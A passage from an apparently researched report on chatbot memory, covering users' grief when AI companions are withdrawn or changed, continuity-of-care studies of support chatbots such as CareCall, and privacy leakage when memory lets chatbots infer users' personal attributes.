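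People can also grieve after choosing to leave. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a married father who uninstalled an app because he was spending more and more time in a fantasy where a knight protected him. He said afterwards that he felt empty and broken. Neither a company's decision nor a change in the companion's personality had caused his loss, and he still remembered their adventures himself.

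Several companies in China withdrew companion features at about the same time. New rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, prohibiting companies from inducing emotional dependence. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* reports that Alibaba's Qwen closed its companion feature that day. ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before deleting them. The two apps' servers are not connected, and users doubted that the transferred characters would be the same.

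One woman had exchanged over 35,000 messages with a Doubao character based on her former boyfriend. She moved her data to Maoxiang and paid to create another version elsewhere, but neither felt the same. Another woman moved characters she had invented for her stories, but gave up because of the advertisements and how easily the AI slipped out of character.

*When AI Companions Disappear* analysed 89 posts on the social network RedNote, with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. Some users described what their companions had lost or kept after such moves. One found that a migrated companion no longer knew their shared past and referred to events that had never happened. Another's companion still spoke lovingly, but without the old warmth. A third could talk naturally with the companion after the move and found that details from earlier conversations were still available. A fourth, who had rebuilt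 a companion, felt it had returned once its character, model and shared memories were together again.

These users judged the results of their own migrations, which involved different apps and different amounts of saved material, so the study cannot establish which missing element mattered most. It does suggest that people can lose the sense of a familiar companion in more than one way.

### What users grieve for

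The table compares the main cases by what changed.

| Case | Stored history | Manner or model | Access | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, December 2020 | Wiped | Unclear | Interrupted for some | Posts tripled, with language of bereavement |
| Replika, February 2023 | No deletion reported | Role-play removed, colder replies | Kept | Negative posts rose by 13 to 25 points |
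| Soulmate, September 2023 | Lost with the service | Lost with the service | Ended | Many survey respondents described a death |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | Stored separately from the model | Model replaced | ChatGPT kept, GPT-4o withdrawn | Negative posts rose by 13 points |
| Doubao, July 2026 | Some of it transferable | Different after migration | Ended, with an alternative app | Some users felt the companion had not survived |
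| Chai trial | Older chats hidden | No change reported | Kept | Complaints, without a measured effect |

The best-measured cases are the changes to Replika in 2023 and ChatGPT in 2025. Users of both grieved even though neither change consisted of deleting their history, so people can grieve without losing stored memories. The experiment with the cold companion also suggests this. The evidence that losing memories is enough to cause grief is much weaker and comes mainly from Replika in 2020, when some users also lost access.

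People's own words suggest they grieve for a particular companion. Boles reports that users of both Replika and ChatGPT said their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else". A changed personality is the best-supported explanation for that feeling. Losing shared memories probably contributes, since some of the Chinese users missed them specifically, but no one has measured how much. Companies have changed personalities more conspicuously than memory, and researchers have studied those changes more closely, so the stronger evidence for personality doesn't show that memory matters less.

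A controlled test would need four groups of people who had used the same companion for some weeks. With their consent, researchers would reset the companion's history for one group, make its manner cooler for another, do both for a third and change nothing for the fourth. They would ask everyone whether it was still the same companion and how much they missed the old one, then restore it. If people felt that the companion had gone when only its history was reset, that would be direct evidence of memory's effect, which these cases lack.

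Grief after a change is also stronger evidence of attachment than of dependence, since it doesn't show that the user relied on the companion without enjoying or benefiting from it. The woman with the simulated boyfriend comes closer to dependence, because her chatting became an addiction that made her cling to the past, but the closure did not cause that problem.

### Notice, export and migration

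Some companies have tried to soften these losses. Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, let users export their conversations when it shifted to business customers. After announcing that it was closing, Embodied, which made a children's companion robot called Moxie, released OpenMoxie to keep the robot's basic functions working without the company's servers. One user in China reported that Qwen let people export and back up conversations, while another said that Doubao did not.

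Do and colleagues offer the broadest evidence on whether such measures help. They compiled 30 disruptions on 19 platforms and analysed 19 of the events using about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. They followed each forum from 90 days before the event to 14 days after it began, and used classifiers to detect expressions of distress. In simplified form, their model is:

expected level = baseline + earlier trend + control forums + jump at the event + change in trend × days since the event

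The control forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, help to adjust for shifts unrelated to companions. Companion-forum members' odds of expressing anxiety in a post or comment rose by 10.1 per cent at an average event. Their odds of expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5 per cent, though the 95 per cent interval narrowly includes zero. If 2 per cent of posts had contained suicidal language beforehand, that rise would bring the figure to about 2.2 per cent.

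The researchers then compared events by how companies had handled them. Where companies provided no practical help, the immediate jump in the odds of expressing loneliness was 49 per cent larger than where they provided some. This gap narrowed over the following days. Events that removed or restricted a way of relating to the companion also produced larger jumps in expressions of loneliness (35 per cent larger) and suicidal thoughts (46 per cent larger). The researchers grouped complete closures with restrictions on services that stayed open, so these figures don't show whether closures and restrictions had different effects.

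Adequate advance notice made no detectable difference to the immediate reaction. Expressions of depression grew slightly faster after events without adequate notice, but this result was uncertain. In a separate experiment cited by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive conversation with an AI ended, especially if they were strongly attached. Notice may help individuals say goodbye without changing the mood of a whole forum. An announcement can also cause distress before the event itself, but the model allowed for only one starting date per event.

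The result on practical help is promising, but it is weak evidence about exports in particular. The category also includes refunds, continued access to an older model, farewell conversations and mental health resources, and companies provided any of these in only 8 of the 30 events. A company that builds an export tool may also handle the rest of the change more carefully.

An exported archive can let a user resume a comforting conversation, but it could also prolong grief. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read about 800 posts on how relationships with AI companions end, and found that people who thought a loss was reversible tended to keep trying to repair it. One user kept loading saved conversations, letters and memories into new chats, only to see the companion "glitch, and die again", and described being addicted to the cycle.

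### Lawsuits over memory and dependence

Some families have sued over harm they say chatbots did to their children. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide alleged that OpenAI had designed several features of GPT-4o to foster psychological dependency. Their list included a persistent memory that held intimate details about the user, along with a humanlike manner, flattery and constant availability. That November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and argued that the boy had misused it.

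A complaint is one side's account, written by its lawyers before a judge or jury has weighed the evidence, but it can still be informative as a case report. Chat logs could show which personal details the chatbot brought up again, when it did so and how the boy replied, but not what he would have done with a chatbot that kept no memory from one day to the next. GPT-4o combined memory with warmth and flattery, so even a verdict for the family would not necessarily establish how much memory had contributed.

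Another suit concerns a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of intensive conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, it alleges that the platform's design encouraged emotional dependency and lacked adequate safeguards. The allegation concerns the design as a whole, not memory in particular, and Character.AI's users have often had to remind its characters of things they had forgotten. The company later barred under-18s from open-ended chat, a change some users described as "absolute hell". In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle the case, so no jury will decide whether the design caused the harm.

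## Continuity of care in deployed support chatbots

A nurse who visits the same patient every week already knows his medical history. She can ask how his knee is, check whether he made the appointment they discussed, and notice that he has been eating less since the spring. A stateless chatbot can't do any of this unprompted. Because it handles each week's answers in isolation, it can miss a slow decline in which each week looks ordinary.

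Memory makes care like the nurse's possible but does not guarantee it. In *From Personalization to Therapeutic Continuity*, Jewell, McAlister and colleagues (2026) argue that most mental health chatbots use memory to keep conversations flowing, without separating clinically important facts from the rest. Such a chatbot might store the name of a patient's dog and the date of her divorce but fail to detect that each of her relapses followed a week of bad sleep. Jewell and colleagues propose storing single events separately from patterns in thought, feeling and behaviour that recur across sessions. Some of the team work for Yuna Health, whose chatbot is their example.

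### Weekly check-in calls in South Korea

The main early field comparison comes from CareCall, the telephone service that keeps short notes on a few topics. South Korea passed a law in 2020 to prevent "lonely deaths" among people who live alone, and CareCall grew out of the same concern. By October 2022 it was calling about 6,000 people, most of them on low incomes, once a week for two or three minutes. In most areas, public officers monitored the recordings and contacted anyone who reported skipped meals, bad sleep or illness, or who stopped answering.

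The first version had no memory. The developers reviewed 721 of its calls and found that users were often frustrated when it forgot their back pain or surgery. They also studied 102 calls made by public officers, who often remembered such things and asked about them. The version with memory, introduced in September 2022, stores information about health, meals, sleep, pets and places the user visits. The developers left out family, which they judged too sensitive for people living alone. They also left out hobbies because several users disliked the questions, including one who said that living from hand to mouth left no room for hobbies.

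Jo and colleagues compared 576 calls that the version with memory made to 66 people with 676 calls that the version without it made to 81 people. All the calls came from the first ten weeks of the service in each area. The researchers coded every exchange for what the user revealed and how the user reacted.

| What the user said | With memory (per 100 calls) | Without memory (per 100 calls) | p |
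|---|---|---|---|
| Details of a health problem | 59.4 | 26.9 | below 0.001 |
| Details of treatment | 31.8 | 13.5 | below 0.001 |
| Details of meals | 17.5 | 4.3 | below 0.001 |
| Details of sleep | 10.9 | 7.8 | 0.36 |
| Details of physical activity | 11.6 | 22.3 | 0.02 |
| Thanks to the chatbot | 87.7 | 49.9 | below 0.001 |
| Complaints to the chatbot | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.18 |

The transcripts help explain the difference in health details. One man using CareCall without memory said in his first call that he had leg pain after back surgery. CareCall kept asking whether he had any discomfort, and he kept giving much the same answer. A man using the version with memory mentioned insomnia in his first call. When CareCall asked about it in the third, he said he had been taking sleeping pills for over 30 years because of trauma from an injury.

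People who used the version with memory talked less about exercise and chores. CareCall limits calls to 15 exchanges, so more talk about health leaves less time for everything else. The developers had also trained it to prioritize health. Memory therefore shifted conversations toward health as well as deepening them, which suits a health service but might be a loss for someone who would rather talk about other topics.

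Within the memory group, each additional memory reference was associated with a 7.7 per cent increase in detailed remarks per call (p < 0.001). Memory references accumulate over the weeks, so this could partly reflect people getting used to the calls. Familiarity seems unlikely to explain all of it, because the number of previous calls made little difference to most of the measures.

### How far to trust the comparison

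Jo and colleagues did not assign people to the two versions at random. They chose two cities and compared an area with memory to one without in each, which helps balance regional differences. But the calls without memory took place between March and May 2022, and those with memory between September and December, when ChatGPT came out and more people may have heard of CareCall. Women made up 74 per cent of the memory group and 60 per cent of the other. The developers had also given the memory version extra training on example conversations, so memory was not the only difference between the versions.

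A bigger problem is how the researchers selected the memory group. They dropped 27 of the 93 people who had answered enough calls, because CareCall had never made a memory reference in their conversations. CareCall could only refer back to things people had told it, so those who said little were more likely to be dropped. The group without memory still included its quiet members. Some of the gap in disclosure would have appeared even if memory had no effect, and it would have been fairer to keep all 93 in the comparison.

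The coding may also have exaggerated the effect of memory. Asking about someone's leg prompts an answer about the leg, and the researchers counted a detail each time a user gave it, even if it was not new. This was reasonable, since an officer learns something from hearing that a person's appetite is still poor. The counts are good evidence that the calls gave officers more useful information, but weaker evidence that users had come to trust the chatbot with more.

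### Being asked again about an illness that won't improve

Jo and colleagues interviewed nine people aged 61 to 81 who used the version of CareCall with memory. Most appreciated the follow-up questions, and some were moved by them. One man said he was lonely and had no connections, so it meant a lot to have someone ask. An 81-year-old woman whom CareCall had asked about her toothache called it "more caring than human beings" because, she said, even a family can't remember everything.

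Others tired of the questions, especially people with chronic conditions. CareCall asked an 86-year-old woman about her back in call after call, and she kept replying that she was too old to get better. It asked a woman who had lost most of her teeth how her teeth were, as if they might recover, and she gave one-word answers. One man opposed the memory altogether. He said older people always have something wrong with them, and he saw no point in bringing it up.

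The version without memory could also upset people with long-standing conditions. A woman who could not walk sighed when it asked whether she exercised regularly. When it asked in a later call whether she had any pain, she told it to stop, because she was always in pain. The version with memory asked the wrong question too, because it would have stored her condition without marking it as permanent. Jo and colleagues suggest asking what eases the symptoms or how they affect daily life, and letting public officers add a note when a condition is long-standing.

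Memory also interfered with the monitoring. A man who took medicine for high blood pressure felt that CareCall's questions about it were too personal, so he mostly said he was doing alright. An officer listening to that call would hear a reassuring answer and might not realize the man was holding back. The interviews can't show how common this was, but it is worth finding out, because the service relies on frank answers.

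### Longer calls from an AI care agent

*Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management* (Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) studies a telephone agent made by the American company Hippocratic AI. The agent talks to patients with conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. The patients in the study had an average age of 72. After each call, a language model revises the patient's notes and removes anything too private or controversial. On the next call, the agent has all the notes and selects which to mention.

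Across 4,415 calls, each memory the agent used was associated with 2.47 more minutes of conversation (95 per cent confidence interval 2.03 to 2.91). This looks like a large effect, since calls lasted 15.5 minutes on average. The researchers interpret the longer calls as a sign of real engagement, because patients could have hung up.

But patients hung up in about half of all calls, and an agent has little chance to mention anything in a two-minute call. Among completed calls alone, the figure fell to 0.54 minutes (0.17 to 0.92), so most of the original association seems to come from the difference between calls that ended early and calls that didn't.

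The direction of causation is also unclear for the remaining half-minute, since a longer call leaves more room for memory references. Sanz Ausin and colleagues reply that the link persisted among the 250 calls that used at least one memory, at 1.83 minutes per memory. That doesn't establish the direction, because a longer call also gives the agent time to mention three memories instead of one. This result also contains a mistake, since the published interval, 3.14 to 5.73, does not include the estimate of 1.83.

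The data contain very little continuity. Patients had an average of 1.05 calls each, and the agent used a memory in only 5.7 per cent of calls. A first call cannot use memories, and with 4,189 patients there should be at most 226 later calls, yet 250 calls reportedly used one. Perhaps some patients had earlier calls that are missing from the data. In any case, the study mostly compares first calls with second calls, and some first calls would have been spent enrolling the patient in the programme. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, region and who placed the call, but not for whether it was the patient's first.

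Memory use had no detectable link with satisfaction. At the end of completed calls, the agent asked patients to rate the call out of ten, and the average was 8.79. Each additional memory used was associated with a rating 0.036 points higher (−0.037 to 0.110). The researchers warn that few of these calls involved memory. Still, even at the upper end of that interval, four memory references would add less than half a point, so using more memories seems unlikely to raise satisfaction much. One well-chosen reference might matter more than four indifferent ones, but the study did not assess whether the memories were accurate or relevant.

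Eight of the nine authors work for Hippocratic AI, which funded the study and paid the ninth author for his work on it. They disclose this, acknowledge the problem of causal direction, and recommend an experiment that switches memory on for some patients and off for others. Hippocratic AI already runs thousands of these calls, so it could do this fairly easily. Until someone runs that experiment, longer calls are a poor reason to think that patients are better off. A call can run long because the patient feels at ease, or because the agent has raised something that takes five minutes to correct.

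### When to bring up a crisis

A missed follow-up matters more when the earlier conversation was about suicide. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested how an assistant with memory supports people in the weeks after a crisis. Testing this on people in danger would be unethical, so they used language models to simulate users based on chat histories donated by 22 people. They varied each person's tone and knowledge of health to create 1,584 simulated users. Each went through several runs of 60 conversations, for 14,256 runs in total. The assistant was a version of Google's open Gemma model that stored facts and dated summaries, much as consumer chatbots do.

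Halfway through most runs, the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. In some of these runs the user never mentioned it again. In others the user came back to it up to three times, sometimes recovering and sometimes stuck. Three mental health professionals helped to define four stages of recovery and the advice that suits each. Breathing exercises suit someone in acute distress, for example, while help with finding a therapist suits someone who has begun to look ahead. The researchers then calculated:

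premature rate = advice ahead of the user's recovery ÷ all advice

lag rate = advice behind the user's recovery ÷ advice given once the user was ready for more

In conversations about a crisis, 7.4 per cent of the advice was premature, compared with 2.3 per cent in calm stretches of the same runs. The rate was highest, at 18.4 per cent, for users whose recovery had stalled, who are perhaps the least able to act on a long-term plan. With anxiety, the assistant also tended to give advice too late. When users who were ready to move on did not return to the crisis, 41.6 per cent of the advice they received was still aimed at an earlier stage.

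The assistant's main failing was leaving things out. It seldom said anything harmful. Only 1.8 per cent of sessions contained something the clinicians considered unproductive, and 68.9 per cent contained at least one thing they recommended.

| Crisis | Expected support missing, user never returned to the crisis | Expected support missing, user returned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe anxiety | 82.7% of sessions | 66.8% |
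| Self-harm | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 59.3% | 30.8% |

The assistant's most common omissions were not following up and not suggesting or working out a plan for what to do next. Memory is supposed to help with both. The assistant did better when the user reopened the subject, but that makes the person who has just been in crisis responsible for continuity.

Min and colleagues did not run the assistant without memory, so their study does not show how much memory helped. Another language model did the scoring. Human annotators agreed with it 69.4 per cent of the time about the user's stage of recovery and 70.7 per cent about the type of advice, so small differences between conditions deserve some caution. In a preliminary test of the memory system, the assistant made 13 recommendations. Three followed from its stored facts, two contradicted them, and the other eight had no clear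 connection to them. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a model can store a lot of information about someone but use little of it in its advice.

The researchers also did not test whether users would want the assistant to raise the crisis first. They point out that checking in might prevent a relapse or might be an unwelcome reminder. One of the companion users described earlier found it jarring to receive "are you okay?" in the middle of karaoke, two days after a low mood. After suicidal thoughts, checking in seems worth the awkwardness, since risk can stay high for some time after a crisis. A service could avoid much of that awkwardness by asking at the end of the first conversation whether and when the user would like it to check in, much as a clinician books the next appointment.

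### Does memory improve treatment?

Memory helps a system produce sessions that look continuous. *MACBT* (2026) describes a tool that supports therapists who treat depression with cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to question distorted thoughts. Its developers compared versions of the tool over three sessions, using scales from 0 to 3.

| Version | Session quality | Continuity | Progress |
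|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.83 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| General summary | 1.89 | 1.52 | 1.47 |
| Memory designed for this therapy | 2.06 | 2.38 | 2.27 |

A general summary closed less than half of the continuity gap between no memory and the specialised version, which supports Jewell and colleagues' argument that a treatment needs its own kind of notes. Removing the plans made between sessions reduced continuity from 2.38 to 1.97. Removing the records of what had been effective barely affected continuity but made the support less personal. However, a system with no memory is bound to score badly on continuity, and the quality of individual sessions improved by less than a quarter of a point. The ratings also assess the system's output, so they don't measure whether patients felt less depressed.

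Studies that measure symptoms have not isolated the effect of memory. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults who used a mental health chatbot built by Slingshot AI. By ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, both large changes. But everyone in the study used the chatbot, and people often seek help when they feel at their worst, so some would have improved anyway. Even if the chatbot caused all of the improvement, the study's design cannot separate the effect of its memory from the effects of its training, its manner or the habit of using it.

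*MEM-STRESS* (2026) reports a field study of two versions of a stress-management chatbot, each used by 30 people. The first version had a memory that included data from wearable sensors. The comparison version repeated the participant's own reflection at the start of every session and offered further check-ins in 56.5 per cent of sessions, but recalled a technique the person had tried before in only 2.1 per cent. A chatbot can evidently offer continued contact while recalling almost nothing useful. Because the first version also had the sensor data, a difference in stress between the groups would not show what remembered conversations contribute.

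Some researchers have deliberately left memory out of their chatbots. The chatbots in *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot randomised trial with Afghan women, had no access even to earlier messages in the same session. Mental illness carries a heavy stigma in Afghanistan, and the researchers feared that a chatbot that recalled what a woman had said would make her uneasy. They acknowledge that this sacrificed continuity, and suggest giving memory to some participants in future to see how it affects their treatment. For a woman whose relatives might disapprove, a chatbot that forgets could be the only one she is willing to use.

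No result here shows that memory improves patients' health. Jewell and colleagues, who favour memory and have a product that uses it, listed its effect on outcomes as an open question in August 2026.

### Noticing danger across conversations

The case for memory is somewhat stronger when it comes to detecting risk, because some warning signs only appear across conversations. A user might ask about medication doses on Monday, mention giving away a guitar on Thursday and mention saying goodbye to a friend on Sunday. OpenAI makes the same general point about threats of violence and other harm, saying that a message that seems harmless alone can be worrying as part of a pattern.

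In May 2026 OpenAI published tests of what it calls safety summaries, notes that give ChatGPT context about risk from earlier in a conversation or from previous ones. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, the summaries increased safe responses by 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent in cases of harm to others. They made no meaningful difference to users' preferences in everyday chats. The tests measured the model's responses, and the effect on actual harm to people is unknown.

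The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If ChatGPT made such a factual error and recorded a novelist's research as a real plan, the novelist might get crisis advice for weeks without knowing why. A note that wrongly recorded a danger as past could be worse. A clinical service can have a person check a note before anyone acts on it, as CareCall's officers can by listening to the call.

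Memory may also help with diagnosis. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* mentions a system that became substantially more accurate in simulated mental health assessments by drawing on dialogue history and medical records. Because the system used both together, the gain can't be credited to remembered conversations alone.

### Telling reliance from dependence

One of the men Jo and colleagues interviewed is 76 and has hardly anyone around him. The chatbot CareCall phones him on Tuesdays at about three in the afternoon, and he sometimes puts off errands to avoid missing the call. He told them it comforts him to be asked about his pills and his legs, though he also gets a little bored because it asks about his legs every week.

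His reliance on the chatbot seems reasonable, since the call takes a couple of minutes, the errands can wait, and he still finds it helpful. A questionnaire on dependence might well flag him anyway, because he plans his day around the chatbot and admits that it can be dull. Under the definition used here, he would become dependent if he kept arranging his Tuesdays around the calls after they had stopped helping him, or if he turned down a neighbour's invitation so that he could be at home for them.

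The amount of use is also weak evidence of whether a support chatbot is helping someone or making them dependent. Someone who needs a daily reminder to take insulin, for example, should use it every day. Hull and colleagues found that people who engaged more with the chatbot had better outcomes. Greater use may have helped them, or people who were already improving may have been more willing to continue. A service that counts longer calls as success, as Sanz Ausin and colleagues recommend, would give the same score to a patient who is getting better and one who can't bring herself to hang up.

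Memory might deepen a user's dependence on a support chatbot, but it can also help the service detect that dependence. The better questions to ask are about the rest of the user's life, such as whether he has seen the doctor he said he would see, whether he talks to other people more or less than he did three months ago, and whether he would be mildly annoyed or unable to cope if the service missed a week. A chatbot without memory could ask all of these, but only one with memory, or a staff member with the notes, could compare his answers with what he said months earlier.

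A service's design can also affect the risk of dependence. CareCall calls users once a week and ends each call after a few minutes, so a lonely user can't talk to it for hours. Public officers follow up when something seems wrong, so the chatbot is more a route to human help than a replacement for it. A companion app that is always available and has no staff behind it could carry a greater risk, even if it kept the same notes on its users.

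Who can use the notes also matters. If only the chatbot can, what it has learned about the man's legs and pills gives him a reason to stay with it, much as a long history does for users of companion apps. If his local officer can read them too, somebody could still ring him on Tuesday and ask about his legs even if the service changed its software or ended the calls.

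## Privacy: what memory draws out, keeps and exposes

CareCall uses its notes about a man to ask about his legs. A hacker, a curious relative or a new owner of the service who read those notes would learn that he is ill and lives alone. A chatbot without memory can carry the same risk, because the company can keep conversations that the chatbot never uses again. To find out how memory itself affects privacy, researchers have to keep the stored record the same and change only whether the chatbot can read it.

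### How hints become facts

Kaneko and colleagues made this comparison with their 300 simulated users, each given 24 attributes from a real person's answers to the 2024 American Community Survey, including age, occupation, income, citizenship, disability and health insurance. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users. Four other models played the support chatbot: two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra), Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash. Each user brought the same 80 everyday requests, one per session, to a chatbot with memory and to one without. The chatbots' instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged finding out about the user.

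Both versions produced a summary after every session, but only the chatbot with memory could read the earlier summaries during a conversation. After every fifth session, the researchers gave the support model all the summaries so far and asked it to infer the 24 attributes. They scored the answers as leakage:

leakage = sum over attributes of (weight × 1 if the inference is correct, or × 0 if not)

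The weights add up to 1 and are lower for attributes that tend to go together, such as personal and household income. The table shows average leakage after 80 sessions.

| Support model | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 60% | 55% |
| Average | 59.3% | 53.3% |

The differences are more informative than the totals because some attributes have only two possible values and are easy to guess. When the researchers gave the same summaries to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the averages rose to 66.3 and 58.5 per cent. The gap took time to appear. Early in the run, the summaries from the chatbot with memory sometimes revealed less because users wrote less to it.

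The extra leakage came from a loop in which the chatbot used its summary to guess at personal details, and the user's replies confirmed them for the next summary. Suppose a user asks for help with sleeping because her shifts keep changing. The summary mentions the changing shifts, which narrows down her job. A week later she asks for cheap lunch ideas, and the chatbot suggests some that will keep through a night on the ward. She does work in a hospital, and she replies that the nurses' fridge is always full. The next summary records her job as a fact, which the chatbot can build on in later conversations. If the guess had been wrong and she hadn't corrected it, the summary could still have recorded it, like the heart surgery in the earlier example. The lunch exchange is invented, but Kaneko and colleagues describe a similar one from their simulations that also begins with changing shifts.

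The timing of the disclosures supports this explanation. In the first session, when there was nothing to remember, users stated an attribute outright in 14.3 per cent of messages with memory and 13.9 per cent without. The rates were also close in the opening messages of later sessions (21.2 and 20.5 per cent). They differed only after the chatbot had replied in those later sessions, when users stated an attribute in 18.5 per cent of messages with memory and 12.1 per cent without. With memory, 38.1 per cent of the chatbot's replies mentioned or assumed something about the user that came only from an earlier session.

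Memory mostly made users state outright what they had already hinted at. With memory, users stated a previously hinted attribute for the first time in 1.5 of every 100 messages, compared with 0.7 without it. For attributes they had never hinted at, the rates were almost the same (0.6 with memory and 0.5 without). Social penetration theory describes a different process, in which people move on to new and more private subjects. The study counted the kind of facts a census collects, so it cannot show whether memory draws out secrets.

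To test whether the loop reinforces itself, the researchers continued the conversations for ten more sessions and removed every mention of a random third of the attributes from the chatbot's replies. Users went on to state 37 of every 1,000 of these attributes for the first time, compared with 58 of every 1,000 of the rest. That reduction was 2.3 times as large as it would have been if each mention had affected only the user's next message.

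Users had no good way to respond to a wrong guess, because correcting it reveals the right answer and ignoring it can leave the mistake in place. They corrected 31 per cent of the wrong details that the chatbot carried forward, and 45 per cent went uncorrected into the next summary. Kaneko and colleagues also ran a version that blocked any message in which a user stated an attribute outright. Leakage with memory still averaged 53.5 per cent, about the same as when the chatbot had no memory and users could write anything.

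Refusing to answer could be revealing too. In the version that blocked outright statements, users without health insurance declined to discuss it more often than those with insurance (21 against 7 per cent). The model correctly identified uninsured users 41 per cent of the time after a refusal and 27 per cent otherwise. It also misjudged insured users more often when they refused. But a language model decided when to refuse, and what it classes as embarrassing may differ from what a person would.

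### Comparing three ways to remember

Kaneko and colleagues repeated the experiment with three memory formats, in one of the few studies to compare designs directly. The first format added a summary after each session. The second used Mem0 to extract facts and update them in place. The third stored summaries but retrieved only the five most relevant to each message. They used Qwen and DeepSeek as the chatbots and Mistral Small 4 to simulate the user. The table averages the results for the two chatbots. Coherence, which another model rated from 1 to 5, measures how well replies fit what the user said in earlier sessions.

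| Format | Leakage without memory | Leakage with memory | Added by memory | Coherence with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries appended | 54.5% | 64.0% | 9.5 points | 4.55 |
| Facts updated in place | 50.5% | 60.5% | 10.0 points | 4.35 |
| Summaries retrieved | 54.5% | 59.0% | 4.5 points | 4.00 |

Retrieval added about half as much leakage as the other formats, probably because the chatbot saw less of the past and brought it up less often. With retrieval, the chatbot mentioned or assumed an attribute in about a third of replies, compared with nearly half with appended summaries, but its replies were also less coherent. Updating facts in place made the record slightly less revealing overall, perhaps because Mem0 overwrites and deletes some of what it stores. But users disclosed just as much to a chatbot that read that record.

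The retrieval version searched summaries rather than transcripts, so this comparison does not include full-history memory. A company that stores every transcript would expose more to an intruder, regardless of what the chatbot brought up in conversation. The researchers also tested only one configuration of each format, and a system that retrieved 20 summaries might behave much like one that loads them all.

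A short instruction removed most of the added leakage in every format. It allowed the chatbot to use what the user had asked for, tried or preferred in earlier sessions, but barred it from stating, assuming or asking about any of the 24 attributes unless the user raised them. In the main experiment, with the same two chatbots, leakage fell from 58 to 53 per cent, the level without memory. Helpfulness hardly changed, and coherence fell only from 4.5 to 4.2, still above the 3.2 without memory. Stripping personal details from the summaries before storing them lowered leakage to 51 per cent but reduced coherence to 3.5.

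This instruction looks like an improvement with few drawbacks for a chatbot that helps with lunches and letters. It might have more drawbacks for a companion, because it covers household members, disability and work, and a user might feel that a companion that never mentioned her children didn't know her. Kaneko and colleagues did not measure closeness.

Simulation let the researchers give both chatbots the same users and requests, check every inference against the truth and replay a conversation with one reply changed. The results are therefore good evidence of how the loop works, but a poor guide to the size of the effect in people, who may get bored, lie, or stop using a chatbot that seems to know too much.

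The pilot with eight people gives some evidence that the effect is not limited to simulated users. Each participant held 30 conversations about their own life with a chatbot whose memory the researchers switched on or off every five sessions. The researchers asked participants not to state any of eight attributes, such as age and income, but by the end the model had correctly inferred between three and six of them. For every participant, the model correctly inferred more attributes for the first time in sessions with memory (three to five) than in sessions without it (none to two). Seven of the eight participants could not recall stating at least one of the attributes that the model got right. Eight people are too few to estimate the size of the effect, though they can indicate its direction.

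### What people think a chatbot stores

Users can protect themselves only if they know what a chatbot stores. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory. Some believed that it lasted only as long as the current chat. Others thought their conversations were used to train the model, and that other users might then come across them. A third group correctly described a system that picks out and summarises what matters. Many, including an AI researcher, said they did not know how it worked or had never used the feature. Not long before, ChatGPT's memory had ended with each chat, so some of the first group may have been out of date.

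Users of companion chatbots may trust the chatbot but worry about the company that runs it. Chiu and Foote (2026), in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, interviewed 15 users of Replika, Character.AI and similar apps. The users were often more willing to confide in the chatbot than in people they knew, because it would not judge them and had no contact with anyone in their lives. Chiu and Foote say the chatbots' memory also encouraged sharing. But users kept some things from the company. One shared relationship troubles and sexual matters but only secrets in the "medium range". Many felt they had little control over what the company did with the information they shared.

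Dash, Wu and colleagues analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026). ChatGPT had saved 96 per cent of the entries without an explicit request. More than half contained something psychological, such as a fear of failure, and 35 per cent of the participants had health information in theirs. OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless asked. The percentages are approximate because a language model classified the entries, and it agreed with human annotators about personal data only 74 per cent of the time.

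Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found much the same rate of automatic saving (95 per cent) in 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They classified 41 per cent of the entries as health disclosures, but most of these contained background details such as age or occupation, and the same classifier rated 82 per cent of all entries as carrying no privacy risk. More worryingly, they found that ChatGPT sometimes saved a passing symptom as a lasting condition, such as "a persistent dry cough". They give examples but do not measure how often this happens.

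Both studies examined ChatGPT's older list of saved facts. The newer background summaries may save different things, but they also work without being asked.

### Trying to make it forget

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told a chatbot something and later wanted it forgotten. Some had needed to share it to get advice on a relationship, a legal problem or their sexual health. Others had been distressed, drunk or short of sleep. Some regretted sharing harsh remarks about themselves or conflicts with colleagues, which lists of sensitive data usually leave out. Whether a detail felt sensitive also depended on the situation. A user might be happy for the chatbot to remember that she works in technology, but not that she is looking for another job.

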